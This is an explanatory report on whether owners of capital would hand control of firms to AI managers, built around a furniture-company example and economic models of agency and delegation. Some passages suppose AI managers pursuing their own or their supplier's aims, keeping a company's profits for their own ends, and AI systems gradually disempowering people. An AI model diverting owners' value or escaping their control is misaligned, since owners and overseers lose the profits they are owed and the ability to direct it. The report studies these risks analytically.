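# Whether owners of capital would delegate control to more capable AI managers

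## Owning, managing and controlling a firm

For centuries, owners have hired other people to run their firms. If AI systems come to manage firms better than people do, owners will have to decide whether to hire the systems instead. For example, a family might own a furniture company with the founder's daughter as chief executive. If an AI system came on the market that would choose products, set prices and plan investment better than she does, the family would have to decide whether to give it her job.

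The family is a *capital owner*, meaning a person or body with a claim on the profits of productive assets such as firms, machines, land or computing power. An *AI manager* is an AI system that makes the decisions a chief executive or fund manager would make, so a system that only advises the daughter does not count. *Delegation* means the family gives another party the right to decide but keeps its claim on the profits.

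Some people expect owners to delegate control to AI managers and go on collecting the profits, much as shareholders in large companies already do with human managers. Others think owners who delegate will lose control of their firms and eventually the firms themselves. A third group expects owners to keep people in charge, even at a cost. All three views draw on ideas that economists and lawyers developed for human managers.

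### What an owner has

Owning a firm usually gives a person a claim on its profits and the right to decide whatever its contracts leave open. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, build their theory of the firm on this right to decide. For example, a publisher might hire a printer for a fixed number of copies, then learn that another run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't provide for one, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart call this authority the residual rights of control, and they treat ownership as little more than having these rights.

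The family's contract with the supplier of an AI manager will have gaps too. For example, nobody may have foreseen that a developer would offer a fortune for the land under the factory. If the family delegated only listed decisions, such as prices, stock and shifts, it decides whether to sell, but if it delegated everything except a list, the AI manager decides. A chief executive's work consists largely of things that nobody listed, so a family that wants the full benefit of a better chief executive has reason to delegate everything except a list, and to keep the right to take the job back.

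One person can hold the claim on a firm's profits while another holds the right to make its decisions. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, gives the example of a child who owns a business while a guardian has the power over it. Economists had spoken of owners and managers, and Means wanted a separate term for control. He defines ownership as having an interest in the firm, control as having power over it, and management as acting for it. An owner can then lose control and remain an owner, which is hard to express using Grossman and Hart's definition of ownership.

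### From shareholders to chief executive

In a company with many shareholders, the shareholders traditionally elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and other officers, sets policy and oversees their work (*Functions And Powers Of Directors*). Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the board either manages the business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise (Delaware Code, *Board of directors; powers; number, qualifications, terms and quorum; committees*). Directors owe the company and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains, and some major transactions need the stockholders' consent as well as the board's.

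An AI manager would take the chief executive's place in this chain, under a board. A family that owns all the shares can replace a board that chooses badly. *Dispersed shareholders*, each holding too few shares to direct the firm, find this much harder.

Means held that a company is controlled by whoever has the actual power to select its board, and he classified the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies of 1929 on that basis. The Ford Motor Company was at one extreme, since Henry Ford and his family owned all of it. Other companies had a majority holder, or a minority holder with a block big enough to dominate (Means drew that line at roughly 20 percent). The Van Sweringen brothers used a pyramid of holding companies to control eight railroads with assets of over $2 billion on an investment of less than $20 million. The Pennsylvania Railroad was at the other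 extreme. Its 20 largest stockholders together held 2.7 percent of the shares, and no director held as much as a tenth of one percent.

At a company like the Pennsylvania Railroad, the existing managers would largely decide whether an AI system should replace them. A small shareholder there could skip the vote or sign it over to a proxy committee chosen by the managers, who could in effect name their own successors. Shareholders did sometimes revolt. In 1929 a group of minority shareholders threw out the managers of the Childs restaurant chain, whose critics said they had made themselves unpopular by trying to turn the customers into vegetarians.

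### Managers with aims of their own

Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle took the argument further the next year in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (Berle and Means 1932), arguing that an investor in a modern corporation gives up so much that he "may become merely recipient of the wages of capital". Their chapter *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control* asks whether the people in control would run the firm for its owners. In their example, a man who controls a company and owns 60 percent of its shares makes a million dollars by selling it property at the company's expense. He loses $600,000 as a shareholder, so he comes out $400,000 ahead, and the other shareholders lose that amount. If he owned 1 percent of the shares, he would come out $990,000 ahead.

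Managers can also cost owners money without being greedy. Berle and Means describe a controlling group that, out of professional pride, improves quality beyond the point that is most profitable for the stockholders. An AI manager whose training had led it to value handsome furniture over profit would cost the family money in the same way.

It is less certain how many firms fitted Berle and Means's description. Means had reasonably reliable information on nearly two-thirds of his 200 companies, and he classified some of the others based on general "street knowledge". Cheffins and Bank (2011), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, report that a series of recent papers has questioned whether a separation of ownership and control was the hallmark of large American companies. The conflict of interest in the 60 percent example does not depend on the number of such firms.

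Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, analysed the conflict as a cost. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to the agent. Suppose an owner who runs his own firm likes thick carpets. While he owns all of it, each dollar the firm spends on carpets costs him a dollar. Once he sells 5 percent of the shares, it costs him 95 cents, so he buys somewhat more carpet. The other shareholders can pay to monitor him, and he can pay to guarantee his good behaviour (which Jensen and Meckling call bonding), but some loss will usually remain. Agency costs are the sum of the monitoring costs, the bonding costs and this residual loss. Here, *agency loss* means the residual loss, which is the value an owner loses because the manager pursues aims other than the owner's.

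In their model the seller bears the whole drop in the firm's value, because buyers foresee the spending on carpets. If the value will drop from V\* to V′ once the owner sells a fraction 1 − α of the firm, buyers offer (1 − α)V′ for that fraction. He keeps shares worth αV′, so his total wealth falls from V\* to V′. This result depends on buyers guessing right on average, but it suggests that a family could not install a bad manager and pass the loss on to whoever buys its shares.

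Jensen and Meckling note that the right to hire and fire the manager has a value of its own, but they leave it to a future paper. The furniture family has to take that value into account.

### Who settles the decision

The family might hope to avoid the difficulty by keeping the final decision, with the AI system making proposals and the daughter approving them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) shows that the right to make the final decision can give its holder little control. It distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, which belongs to the party whose judgement actually settles the decision.

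In their model a principal and an agent both try to find out which of several projects is best. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. A principal who knows the answer picks her own favourite, worth B to her. A principal who does not know does best to rubber-stamp the agent's proposal, because a blind choice could be disastrous, while the agent's favourite is worth on average a fraction α of B to her. She can therefore expect

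E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B,

less the cost of the effort she puts into learning.

As an invented example for the furniture company, let B be 100 and α be 0.8, so that the AI system's aims are fairly close to the daughter's. The system finds the answer 95 percent of the time and she finds it 10 percent of the time. She then settles 10 percent of the decisions and the system settles 85.5 percent, although she has formal authority over all of them. In the remaining 4.5 percent, neither knows the answer and nothing happens. Her expected benefit is 78.4. It would be 76.5 if she had given up the right to overrule the system, so that right is worth about 2 to her.

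Aghion and Tirole also find a benefit in giving up the veto. An agent whom nobody can overrule has more reason to gather information, and if e rose from 0.95 to 0.98 as a result, the daughter would do slightly better without her veto. This argument relies on a human agent working harder when he expects to get his way, and it may well not carry over to software. Rubber-stamping requires only a manager who knows far more than the owner and whose aims are not too far from hers.

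Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to the commercial language models that companies already use for advice. When such a model supplies the options and frames the trade-offs, it can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off on the decisions. Park adds that the vendor's training limits how far the model's recommendations can move. The company therefore delegates to a system whose limits an outsider has set, which Park calls stacked delegation.

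Park tested this on 20 scenarios, each with two options, by changing the circumstances and checking whether the recommendation changed too. Meta's Llama model was much less able to shift after alignment training, in which a developer fits a model to chosen values, than before it. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so, but Park could not compare them with their versions from before this training, so the evidence that it caused their rigidity is indirect. The tests covered only advice, not running a company, but they suggest that, unlike the daughter's human rivals for the job, an AI manager would pursue some aims set by its supplier, which the family could not renegotiate.

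### When delegating pays

An owner gains by delegating only if their share of the extra value exceeds what staying in charge is worth to them. This *delegation condition* is the report's simplification of the ideas above, and none of the economists states it in this form.

Suppose the furniture company is worth 100 under its owner's management, in millions of dollars, say. An AI manager would make it worth 130. The owners pay a fee of 5, which covers the system and the cost of watching it, and the agency loss is 10. The net gain is 130 − 5 − 10 − 100 = 15. On the other side are the *private benefits of control*: what a controlling owner gets from being in charge that other shareholders do not share, such as status, perks or a job for an heir. With s for the owner's share of the firm, G for the net gain and C for the private benefits, the owner delegates if

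s × G > C.

A sole owner who values control at 8 gains 15 by delegating, so they delegate. Suppose instead that the family has sold 60 percent of the shares and kept 40 percent. It still has enough votes to choose who manages the firm, which makes it a *controlling owner*. Its share of the gain is only 6, less than the 8 it would give up, so it keeps the daughter in her job. The other shareholders miss out on a gain of 9. They might pay the family to step aside, if the two sides could agree on a price.

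Small changes in the figures reverse these answers. With control worth 8, the family would delegate if it owned more than about 53 percent, or if the AI manager could make the firm worth more than 135. A sole owner would refuse if they expected the agency loss to exceed 17. A shareholder with 1 percent gains 0.15 and gives up nothing, so they always favour delegation but have no power to bring it about.

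The condition treats as fixed several things that would change in practice. The fee may include an *agency rent*, the part of a manager's pay above the least it would accept, which the owner pays because nobody can fully monitor the manager. The family can only guess at the agency loss when it makes its choice, and the manager may understand the business better than the family does. The condition also depends on the family being able to reverse its choice, which is a large assumption after ten years in which no family member has run anything.

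### Management, profits and ownership

Arguments about AI and capital often conflate whether owners hand over management, whether they still collect the profits, and who the owners are. The Pennsylvania Railroad's stockholders handed over management but kept their claim on the profits. A family that delegates to AI managers might keep its legal claim but lose the money to the AI's supplier, to insiders, or conceivably to AI systems. *Leakage* is value created with owners' capital that ends up belonging to someone else.

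The law protects owners against leakage, and Berle and Means thought it was the only enforceable protection a shareholder had. If managers owe shareholders no duty that a court will enforce, they wrote, the shareholder has a piece of paper whose value depends on the good nature, good faith or economic advantage of the people in charge. Ownership can also pass from many families to a few, or from families to governments, while the same managers keep running the same firms.

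An *ownership return* is income that a person gets for owning an asset, whoever manages it. While the daughter runs the company, the family gets an ownership return, pay for her work, and the private benefits of control. After the family delegates control, it has to live on the ownership return alone. *Rent* is income above what it takes to keep an asset or person in its present use. If the owner of a workshop would keep letting it out for as little as 20 a year but gets 50, the extra 30 is rent.

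The *capital share* is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. If national income is 100 and workers receive 60, the capital share is 40 percent. That 40 could go to a thousand families who run their own firms, or to every citizen through a fund that no citizen directs.

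## The case that owners will hand over management and keep the profits

On the view most favourable to owners, an AI manager is just another hired manager, and a cheap one. The owners replace their chief executive with an AI system and profits rise. Competition among AI suppliers holds down the fee, so the owners keep almost all the extra profit. The furniture family would give up a job for the daughter but have a bigger income.

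### Owners who already delegate

Most shareholders have never set a price or chosen a product at the companies they own, and many have never chosen the companies either. According to the *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* from the Investment Company Institute, the American fund industry's trade body, US funds held 33 percent of the value of US corporate equities at the end of 2025. That year 72.7 million American households owned mutual funds, which pool savers' money and invest it in securities. A household with a share fund delegates twice, because the fund's managers choose the shares and usually vote them, and the companies' managers run the companies.

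Savers are also changing the kind of fund they use. The Investment Company Institute reports that they withdrew a net $552 billion from mutual funds in 2025, while exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade on a stock exchange, issued a net $1.5 trillion of new shares. Many exchange-traded funds are index funds, which buy the shares on a published list and so leave their managers little to decide. Index funds still own only a small part of the US stock market, according to the heading of an institute chart reproduced by S&P Global.

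Delegating management while keeping the profits costs very little. The Investment Company Institute's *Mutual Fund and ETF Fees Remained Near Historic Lows in 2025* gives an average annual fee of 0.14 percent of assets for exchange-traded funds that track share indexes, and 0.40 percent for mutual funds that hold shares. At the 0.14 percent fee, an investor with $10,000 pays $14 a year and, if the shares return 5 percent, keeps $486 of the $500 gain. Shane Worner, an economist at the institute, attributes the low fees to competition, economies of scale and investors' growing preference for cheap funds.

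These investors had no control to give up, though, so we can learn little from the figures about a family that holds 40 percent of the votes and has a daughter running the company. The figures also cover delegation to people, who owe legal duties that a court can enforce.

### Why good chief executives cost so much

Human chief executives are much more expensive than index funds. Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, explain this with a model in which firms compete for managers. A firm worth S gains S × C × T from a chief executive of talent T, where C is a constant for how much talent matters (a different C from the private benefits of control). The same talent is worth ten times as much at a firm ten times as large, so the largest firm outbids the others for the best manager, the second-largest gets the second-best, and so on. Let n be a firm's place in the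 ranking by size, and w its chief executive's pay. In the simplest version of the model,

w′(n) = C × S(n) × T′(n).

In words, moving one place up the ranking of managers costs a firm exactly what the small improvement in talent is worth to it.

Gabaix and Landier then infer chief executives' talent from their actual pay. In their data for 2004, the median chief executive among the 500 best paid earned $8.34 million, and the 250th-largest firm was worth $25 billion (both in 2000 dollars). If that firm could replace its chief executive with the best one in the economy at no extra salary, its value would rise by 0.016 percent, or about $4 million. But the best chief executive earns over 500 percent more than the 250th, or roughly $44 million extra, so the 250th firm keeps the manager it has.

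The calculation assumes that pay reflects competition for talent. On the rival "skimming" view, managers with weak boards set their own pay. Gabaix and Landier reply that, taken literally, this would mean the average American chief executive steals about 80 percent of his pay, which they find implausible. However, they admit that their model doesn't fit the years before 1970, when pay stayed flat for decades, or Japan in the 1980s. The model did better in a later test. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found that firm value fell by 17 percent and chief executives' pay by 28 percent between 2007 and 2009, and that they then recovered by 19 and 22 percent.

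Owners could save money by switching to AI managers whether executive pay reflects scarce talent or managers skimming from the company. If it reflects scarce talent, copying that talent with AI should bring the price down. If it reflects skimming, owners who replace the manager keep the money, although a manager powerful enough to skim may also be able to stop the board from replacing him.

### What a copy would cost

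In Gabaix and Landier's model, each manager runs one firm at a time. Autor (2026), in *14.662 Spring 2026 Lecture Slides 9*, calls this indivisibility, meaning that nobody can combine several workers into one super-worker, so someone has to assign each person to a job. A supplier can run the same AI manager at a thousand firms at once, so firms no longer have a reason to pay extra for the best one. In the model, a chief executive earns the pay of the least talented manager in the market plus the value of every step in talent above that. If every firm can have a copy of the best manager, there are no steps, and every firm pays the minimum. For a copy, that minimum is the cost of running it, rather than what a human manager could earn elsewhere.

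That extends the model well beyond its makers' intended use, but a milder calculation of theirs points the same way. When firms draw their managers from a larger pool of candidates, managers' pay falls. By their estimates, a pool ten times as large would cut pay by about 78 percent. They also find that if a tenth of firms decided to pay twice as much as similar firms, all managers' pay would double, because the firms would be bidding for a fixed number of people. A supplier of AI managers could meet such extra demand by running more copies, if there were enough computers.

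Suppose competition cut the furniture company's fee for the AI manager from 5 to 1. The net gain from delegating would rise from 15 to 19. A sole owner who already wanted to delegate would have more reason to. A family with 40 percent of the shares would get 7.6 of that gain, which is still less than the 8 it values control at, so it would keep the daughter in her job. The lower fee strengthens the case for delegating, but at these figures the family would delegate only if the AI were also a better manager.

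An AI manager may have to be much better than the best human chief executive to persuade owners to hand over control. Gabaix and Landier's estimates imply that one merely as good as the best would add 0.016 percent to the value of the 250th-largest firm and save it $8.34 million a year in pay, worth another 0.033 percent. A controlling owner who enjoys being in charge would hardly notice these gains. They could be larger at smaller firms. Gabaix and Landier cite research finding wide differences in talent among managers of medium-sized companies, and they suggest that family firms may face less pressure to choose managers well.

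Owners may not keep all the extra value that cheap AI managers create. If every furniture maker hires the same AI manager, they will all cut costs, and competition will pass much of the saving to people who buy furniture. An owner keeps the part that depends on something rivals can't copy, such as a well-known brand, a good site or a patent. Owners of such assets would earn more rent as management, once scarce, becomes plentiful. The owner of an ordinary factory might not, since a rival can build another. Whether capital in general would stay scarce depends largely on how easily it can replace workers.

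### Rules in place of managers

AI might also restore some of the power that Berle and Means thought owners had lost. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, starts with why owners delegate. A buyer told to pay a fixed price for raw materials misses the chance to pay less when the market falls. If told to buy at the lowest price, the buyer may end up with poor materials or a supplier in trouble with its regulators. So the firm leaves the decision to the buyer.

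If a machine could weigh all these things, Fagan argues, a manager's discretion would be worth less. The owners could give the machine detailed instructions and put them in the company's charter, its by-laws or a contract. They could turn parts of the business that need no human manager into separate entities and have machines oversee those too. A manager would resemble a trustee who looks after property, and the duties of loyalty and care would matter less because managers would have less discretion. Fagan's example is a newsletter run by unsupervised software, which compiles it from the web, emails it to subscribers and charges them for it.

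Fagan concedes that no corporation has eliminated managers' discretion, because circumstances change in ways that people can't foresee. This exception covers much of a chief executive's job. The furniture family can write a rule for reordering timber, but not for an event like the developer's bid for its land. An AI manager could deal with the bid only by using its own discretion, so the family would be replacing one manager's discretion with another's.

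Most of Fagan's article is about one way owners might lose the profits altogether. If the record of who owned the newsletter disappeared, the software would keep publishing and collecting payments. He thinks this is a minor problem today, since owners identify themselves to take their profits, but anonymous payments could make it worthwhile to hide ownership and avoid tax. In many such cases he would give the software to whoever first gained control of it.

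### Control from headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, that AI makes central control more efficient. They are answering Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is held by people on the spot, who can't pass it on to a planner.

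Their model builds on Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership, and one of their illustrations is a chain of cafes. Either headquarters owns the cafes or each local manager owns hers. A manager who owns her cafe has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat, because she could still profit from it if she fell out with headquarters. Headquarters, if it owns all the cafes, can make them work together. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of extra effort, and α the fraction of that value (before any multiplying) that a manager could get without headquarters. With two cafes, central ownership is sure to be better if

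λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, joint direction has to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

This assumes that headquarters can obtain local managers' knowledge. If that knowledge can't be transferred, local ownership is always better in the model, as Hayek would have expected. But AI turns the knowledge into data that headquarters can own. Walmart's analysts, who work from detailed sales data, may now know more about a town's taste in ice cream than the shopkeeper does.

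AI also increases the number of cafes that headquarters can attend to. With N cafes, of which headquarters can handle K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

In a chain of 100 cafes with α at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 of them, but only about 1.2 if AI lets it handle all 100.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that AI will lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their evidence is mostly about older technology. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers chose what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 percent of the market in the 1970s and have over 40 percent today.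 Heavier spending on information technology tends to go with larger firms and more concentrated industries. None of this shows what AI managers would do, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that past trends may not predict the effects of stronger AI. They also list forces that work against their prediction, including rare situations that machines handle badly, laws that require human oversight, and people's preference for having a human make certain decisions.

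Even if the predictions are right, the power goes to headquarters. In a chain with dispersed shareholders, it goes to the senior managers, whom shareholders already find hard to remove. A controlling owner who runs headquarters would gain power, and so might a family that used AI to supervise its own shops. Many small owners would more likely sell to a chain. In American retail, single-shop firms' share of sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007. A shopkeeper who sells to a chain in exchange for its shares hands over management and keeps a claim on profits, much as this view expects, but does so without choosing an AI manager.

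Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that contracts between machines will also have gaps, so AI agents may need residual rights of control to act when something unforeseen happens. This complicates matters for owners, because Grossman and Hart nearly equate those rights with ownership.

### Firms without human managers

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel imagines a firm with no human staff in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, review every piece of code and conduct every negotiation. Because the copies have the same goals, none of them works against the firm's interests, and the agency loss among employees disappears. Patel says he is 25 percent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

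He is less hopeful about outside shareholders. In a footnote, he says their conflict with managers would get worse, since the AI managers would know everything about the firm and the shareholders would know roughly as little as they do now. This is a serious concession, because owners can't be sure of collecting the profits unless they know what the profits are.

Patel also gives a reason to doubt that AI managers will be cheap. Each copy costs only the computing power it uses, but he thinks it could be worth $100 billion a year to Google to have its central AI system simulate rivals and test strategies. If competing firms try to outthink one another, much of the extra profit will go to whoever owns the chips and data centres. Those are capital owners too, but the owners of the competing firms will lose that profit. Patel expects a firm's own data to be its main protection. General Motors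 could hire or copy any number of Tesla's engineers and still lack Tesla's self-driving software and the driving records behind it.

One objection is that such a firm would have no use for Pichai, since AI systems that do every other job better than people will presumably be better chief executives too. A believer in delegation can accept this, because the owners can replace him with an AI system and keep their shares. But the same reasoning applies to the board. In *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, many companies keep a human board of directors but have effectively no humans in management. If Aghion and Tirole are right, such a board would have formal authority but little real authority.

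### If few companies supply the managers

The argument that prices will fall to the cost of running a copy depends on rival suppliers having equally good systems. Software can cost almost nothing to copy and still sell for a high price if customers have no good alternative. Autor makes a related point about matching managers to firms. If quality rises smoothly from one manager to the next, each has a close substitute and there is nothing to bargain over. If quality jumps on one side of the market, that side takes all the surplus. By the same reasoning, a supplier with a clear lead over its rivals would take the surplus.

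In the earlier example, the furniture company is worth 100 under the daughter and 130 under the best AI manager, the agency loss is 10, and a sole owner values control at 8. The owner would accept any fee below 12. A lone supplier could charge almost that much, leaving the owner almost no better off for handing over management. If a second supplier offered a system that would make the company worth 128, with the same agency loss and a fee of 1, the owner could get 117 after the agency loss and fee. The first supplier could then charge at most 3. The owner's profit from delegating therefore depends heavily on how good the second-best system is.

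There are reasons to expect few suppliers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that the computing power used to train leading AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Suppliers must charge somewhat more than the running cost to recover the cost of training and keep building better systems. The markup need not be large, because a supplier can spread the training cost over many customers. Fund managers also benefit from economies of scale, and their fees have fallen. However, two funds that track the same index are nearly identical, and an investor can switch between them in a few days. The family would find it much harder to leave an AI manager that, after ten years, might hold most of what anyone knows about the furniture company. The family could protect itself by insisting from the start that it own the records and be able to pass them to another supplier.

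The fallback could also get worse. If other furniture makers adopted the best system first, the company might be worth only 80 under the daughter. If the AI manager would still make it worth 130, a sole owner would now accept any fee below 32. At a fee of 31, the company would be worth 89 to its owner, less than the 100 it was worth before anyone sold AI managers.

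## The case that handing over management ends human control of capital

The furniture family could lose money to a lone supplier of AI managers and still own its company. But some writers think that if AI systems run the economy, human owners will hold a shrinking share of its capital, even if nobody steals from them.

Beren Millidge, who writes about AI on his website, makes this case in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. He is responding to the idea that humanity could live off its capital while AI systems do the work, as landlords live off rent. Even if people start out owning all the capital and the change is peaceful, he expects their share of the economy to shrink quickly.

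### How owners could lose ground

One of Millidge's reasons is that capital changes form. Before the Industrial Revolution, most capital was farmland. Factories and railways then earned much more than land and could expand much faster, so industrialists who started with less overtook the landowners. AI could also create new kinds of capital, such as AI systems and computing power. A family with its whole fortune in a furniture factory would then own something that mattered less and less.

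The family could sell some of its shares and invest in a little of everything. Millidge doubts that this would work, because most of the growth in an economic revolution happens in a few new industries, often in companies that outsiders can't easily buy into. An index fund holds companies that are already large, and no fund holds every start-up in Silicon Valley. Many fast-growing firms also fund their expansion from profits, so their founders keep most of the shares. This is truer of websites than of AI suppliers, which need ever more computing power and have to give investors a stake to pay for it.

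Owners also lose value because they can't charge each customer the most that customer would pay. Suppose the family has two identical workshops to let, and two AI-run businesses want them. One would make 60 a year there before rent and the other 100, but the family can't tell which is which. It gets more by letting both at 60, for a total of 120, than by letting one at 100. So it asks for 60, and the more profitable business keeps 40, which it can invest. Millidge thinks owners would lose value this way even if they all acted together as a monopoly, since nobody can predict what a new technology will earn.

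He also points out that investors know far less about a company than its managers do, and he expects AI managers to widen the gap. People might therefore lose practical control of their companies long before they lose ownership.

The scarcer side in a bargain gains more from it. Millidge says that under feudalism, many would-be tenants competed for land held by few landowners, so landowners could take nearly all of a farm's surplus. In the Industrial Revolution, few people knew how to run a factory and many landowners had sites to offer, so the industrialists did well. But if several suppliers compete, AI managers will be as plentiful as feudal tenants, and owners should do well. Millidge himself expects fast growth to make capital scarce and its returns high.

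### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Millidge's main evidence is the decline of the landowning aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. He writes that within 100 to 200 years it had become a minor player at best. In Britain, the aristocracy's wealth lasted longer than this suggests and fell for a different reason.

Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, used probate records, which give the value of what a person left at death. They found that the decline of the hereditary peers began only after the First World War, about a century and a half after the first factories, and not in the farming depression of the 1870s, as earlier historians had thought. They found no link between peers' wealth and the price of farmland, and they infer that many peers had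 moved money out of land before its price collapsed. The evidence is indirect, because the records give only a total for each person, but it suggests that the peers managed the kind of switch that Millidge thinks is so hard. Peers' average wealth was over £20 million in today's money in the first decades of the twentieth century and later fell to about £5 million, according to *The British aristocracy*, an article in The Conversation on the same research.

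The fall coincided with a rise in inheritance tax. Parliament doubled the top rate from 20 to 40 percent just after the war, and by 1950 it had reached 80 percent. Other rich people lost ground too. The share of Britain's wealth owned by the richest 1 percent fell from about 70 percent at the end of the nineteenth century to less than 20 percent in the early 1980s. Bond and Morton conclude that the peers declined because they were rich, rather than because aristocrats were unfit for modern business. Some of the missing money probably never left the families, since peers could avoid the tax by giving property away early or putting it in trusts.

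Millidge's comparison partly holds. The records begin in 1858, when Britain had already industrialised, and the peerage kept admitting newly rich people whose fortunes raised the average. A family can also keep its fortune while its share of the economy shrinks, which is mainly what he predicts. But the peers' heaviest losses came from taxes passed by Parliament, not from competition with industrialists. By then, the people who taxed them had replaced them as the country's ruling class.

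### The arithmetic of leakage

Millidge's most general argument is that growth dilutes old fortunes unless their owners capture all the new wealth. Suppose people own everything at first, and in each round a fraction ℓ of their holdings leaks to AI systems. After n rounds, people own a share of

(1 − ℓ)ⁿ.

The owners' share halves in about 69 rounds with a leak of 1 percent, and in about 7 rounds with a leak of 10 percent. Millidge guesses that established owners today capture less than half of new value, and a 50 percent leak would halve their share in a single round. He adds that faster growth makes the rounds shorter.

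He doesn't say exactly what a round is, and this matters a great deal. The formula assumes that owners lose part of everything they have, but new fortunes can appear without the old ones vanishing. Suppose instead that owners keep what they already have and lose only a fraction ℓ of each year's gains, while AI systems keep all of theirs. If both earn the same rate of return and reinvest everything, people's wealth grows at only 1 − ℓ times the economy's rate. By the time the economy has grown by a factor of G, they own a share of

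1 / G^ℓ.

| Leak from each year's gains | People's share after tenfold growth | People's wealth after tenfold growth | People's share after hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 98 percent | 9.8 times as much | 95 percent |
| 10 percent | 79 percent | 7.9 times as much | 63 percent |
| 30 percent | 50 percent | 5 times as much | 25 percent |
| 50 percent | 32 percent | 3.2 times as much | 10 percent |

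At a leak of 30 percent, tenfold growth leaves people five times richer but with half their former share of the economy. At 1 percent, their share would hardly change. Nobody has measured how large the leak to AI systems would be, and Millidge's guess about today's economy concerns wealth that passes from some people to others. Even without a leak, the human share could fall once AI systems owned some capital, because people spend part of their profits on living and an AI system might reinvest everything.

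People could become five times richer and still be able to buy less land and electricity than before. If the economy grew tenfold and AI systems bid up the prices of both at the same rate, people with five times the money could buy only half as much.

### Whether AI systems can own anything

None of this ends human ownership unless AI systems can own assets and reinvest the proceeds. If the business that rents the family's workshop belongs to human shareholders, its extra 40 goes to them. The family loses, other people gain, and humanity's share stays the same.

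AI systems have no legal right to own property today, but they could gain similar control informally. An AI manager could keep profits inside a company and spend them on its own aims while the shareholders still held their shares. A business could also keep running after its owners had lost track of it, like the newsletter in Fagan's example.

If AI systems reliably served their owners, there would be little leakage. It would be as if most of the industrialists had worked for the aristocracy and sent it their profits. The family would have one AI system to work out what each tenant could pay and another to find promising new companies. The argument therefore depends largely on whether AI systems pursue their owners' aims, that is, on how large the agency loss is.

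Millidge wants governments to pass laws that keep AI systems under human control, because he expects economic pressure to give them more autonomy gradually. He expects this even though he thinks firms have little reason to build independent agents when obedient ones are more useful. He would prevent the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves, and he would have people keep a monopoly on long-term, independent planning. An AI manager that plans a company's investments for the next ten years comes close to what he wants to prevent, and it would need to stay bound by the owners' instructions throughout.

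### An economy that no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from owners to everyone. It argues that the economy serves people mainly because it depends on them. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent, so firms need people as workers and customers. If AI systems did the work, most people would lose their wages and much of their influence as customers. Owners would still have money, but AI systems would make a growing share of the decisions about how to use it.

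Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push owners into delegating. A firm that insisted on strict human oversight would make slower and worse decisions than its rivals, and might fail. The furniture family could keep the daughter in charge only by accepting a growing loss.

They describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than now, but have less and less say in what the economy does. Millidge expects roughly this. He thinks people will probably live much better than today, just as a minor rich person now may live better than a powerful lord did centuries ago, and that their political power will outlast their economic power. In the worse one, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because firms stop making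 goods that only people want.

Owners also need a government that enforces their claims. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments look after their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They compare a state that lives off taxes on AI profits to one that lives off oil and can ignore its people. Large owners would have less to fear from such a state than other people would, since oil states often use the money to keep powerful families loyal. But the comparison suggests that keeping their property would depend on being useful to whoever ran the state.

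Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on AI ownership of assets, taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight of critical decisions. They expect these to be stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs, the harder firms will try to get round it, and countries that adopt such rules may fall behind those that don't. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

Their argument rests on incentives and historical comparisons, including Millidge's comparison with the aristocracy, and they don't estimate how fast or how far the process would go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power gradually.

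### Whether property law would last

Millidge and his opponents mostly assume that the law will keep protecting property. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital* (2026) challenges this assumption in a reply to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel. Trammell and Patel predict that once robots can replace all human labour, nearly all income will go to the robots' owners. Their main concern is inequality among those owners.

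Mowshowitz agrees that this follows from their assumptions, but he lists several that they leave unstated:

- People survive and thrive in such a world.
- People remain the main owners of capital.
- People keep control of their decisions and invest sensibly, although AI systems are far cleverer than they are.
- The law respects private property indefinitely and at any scale, up to the ownership of galaxies.

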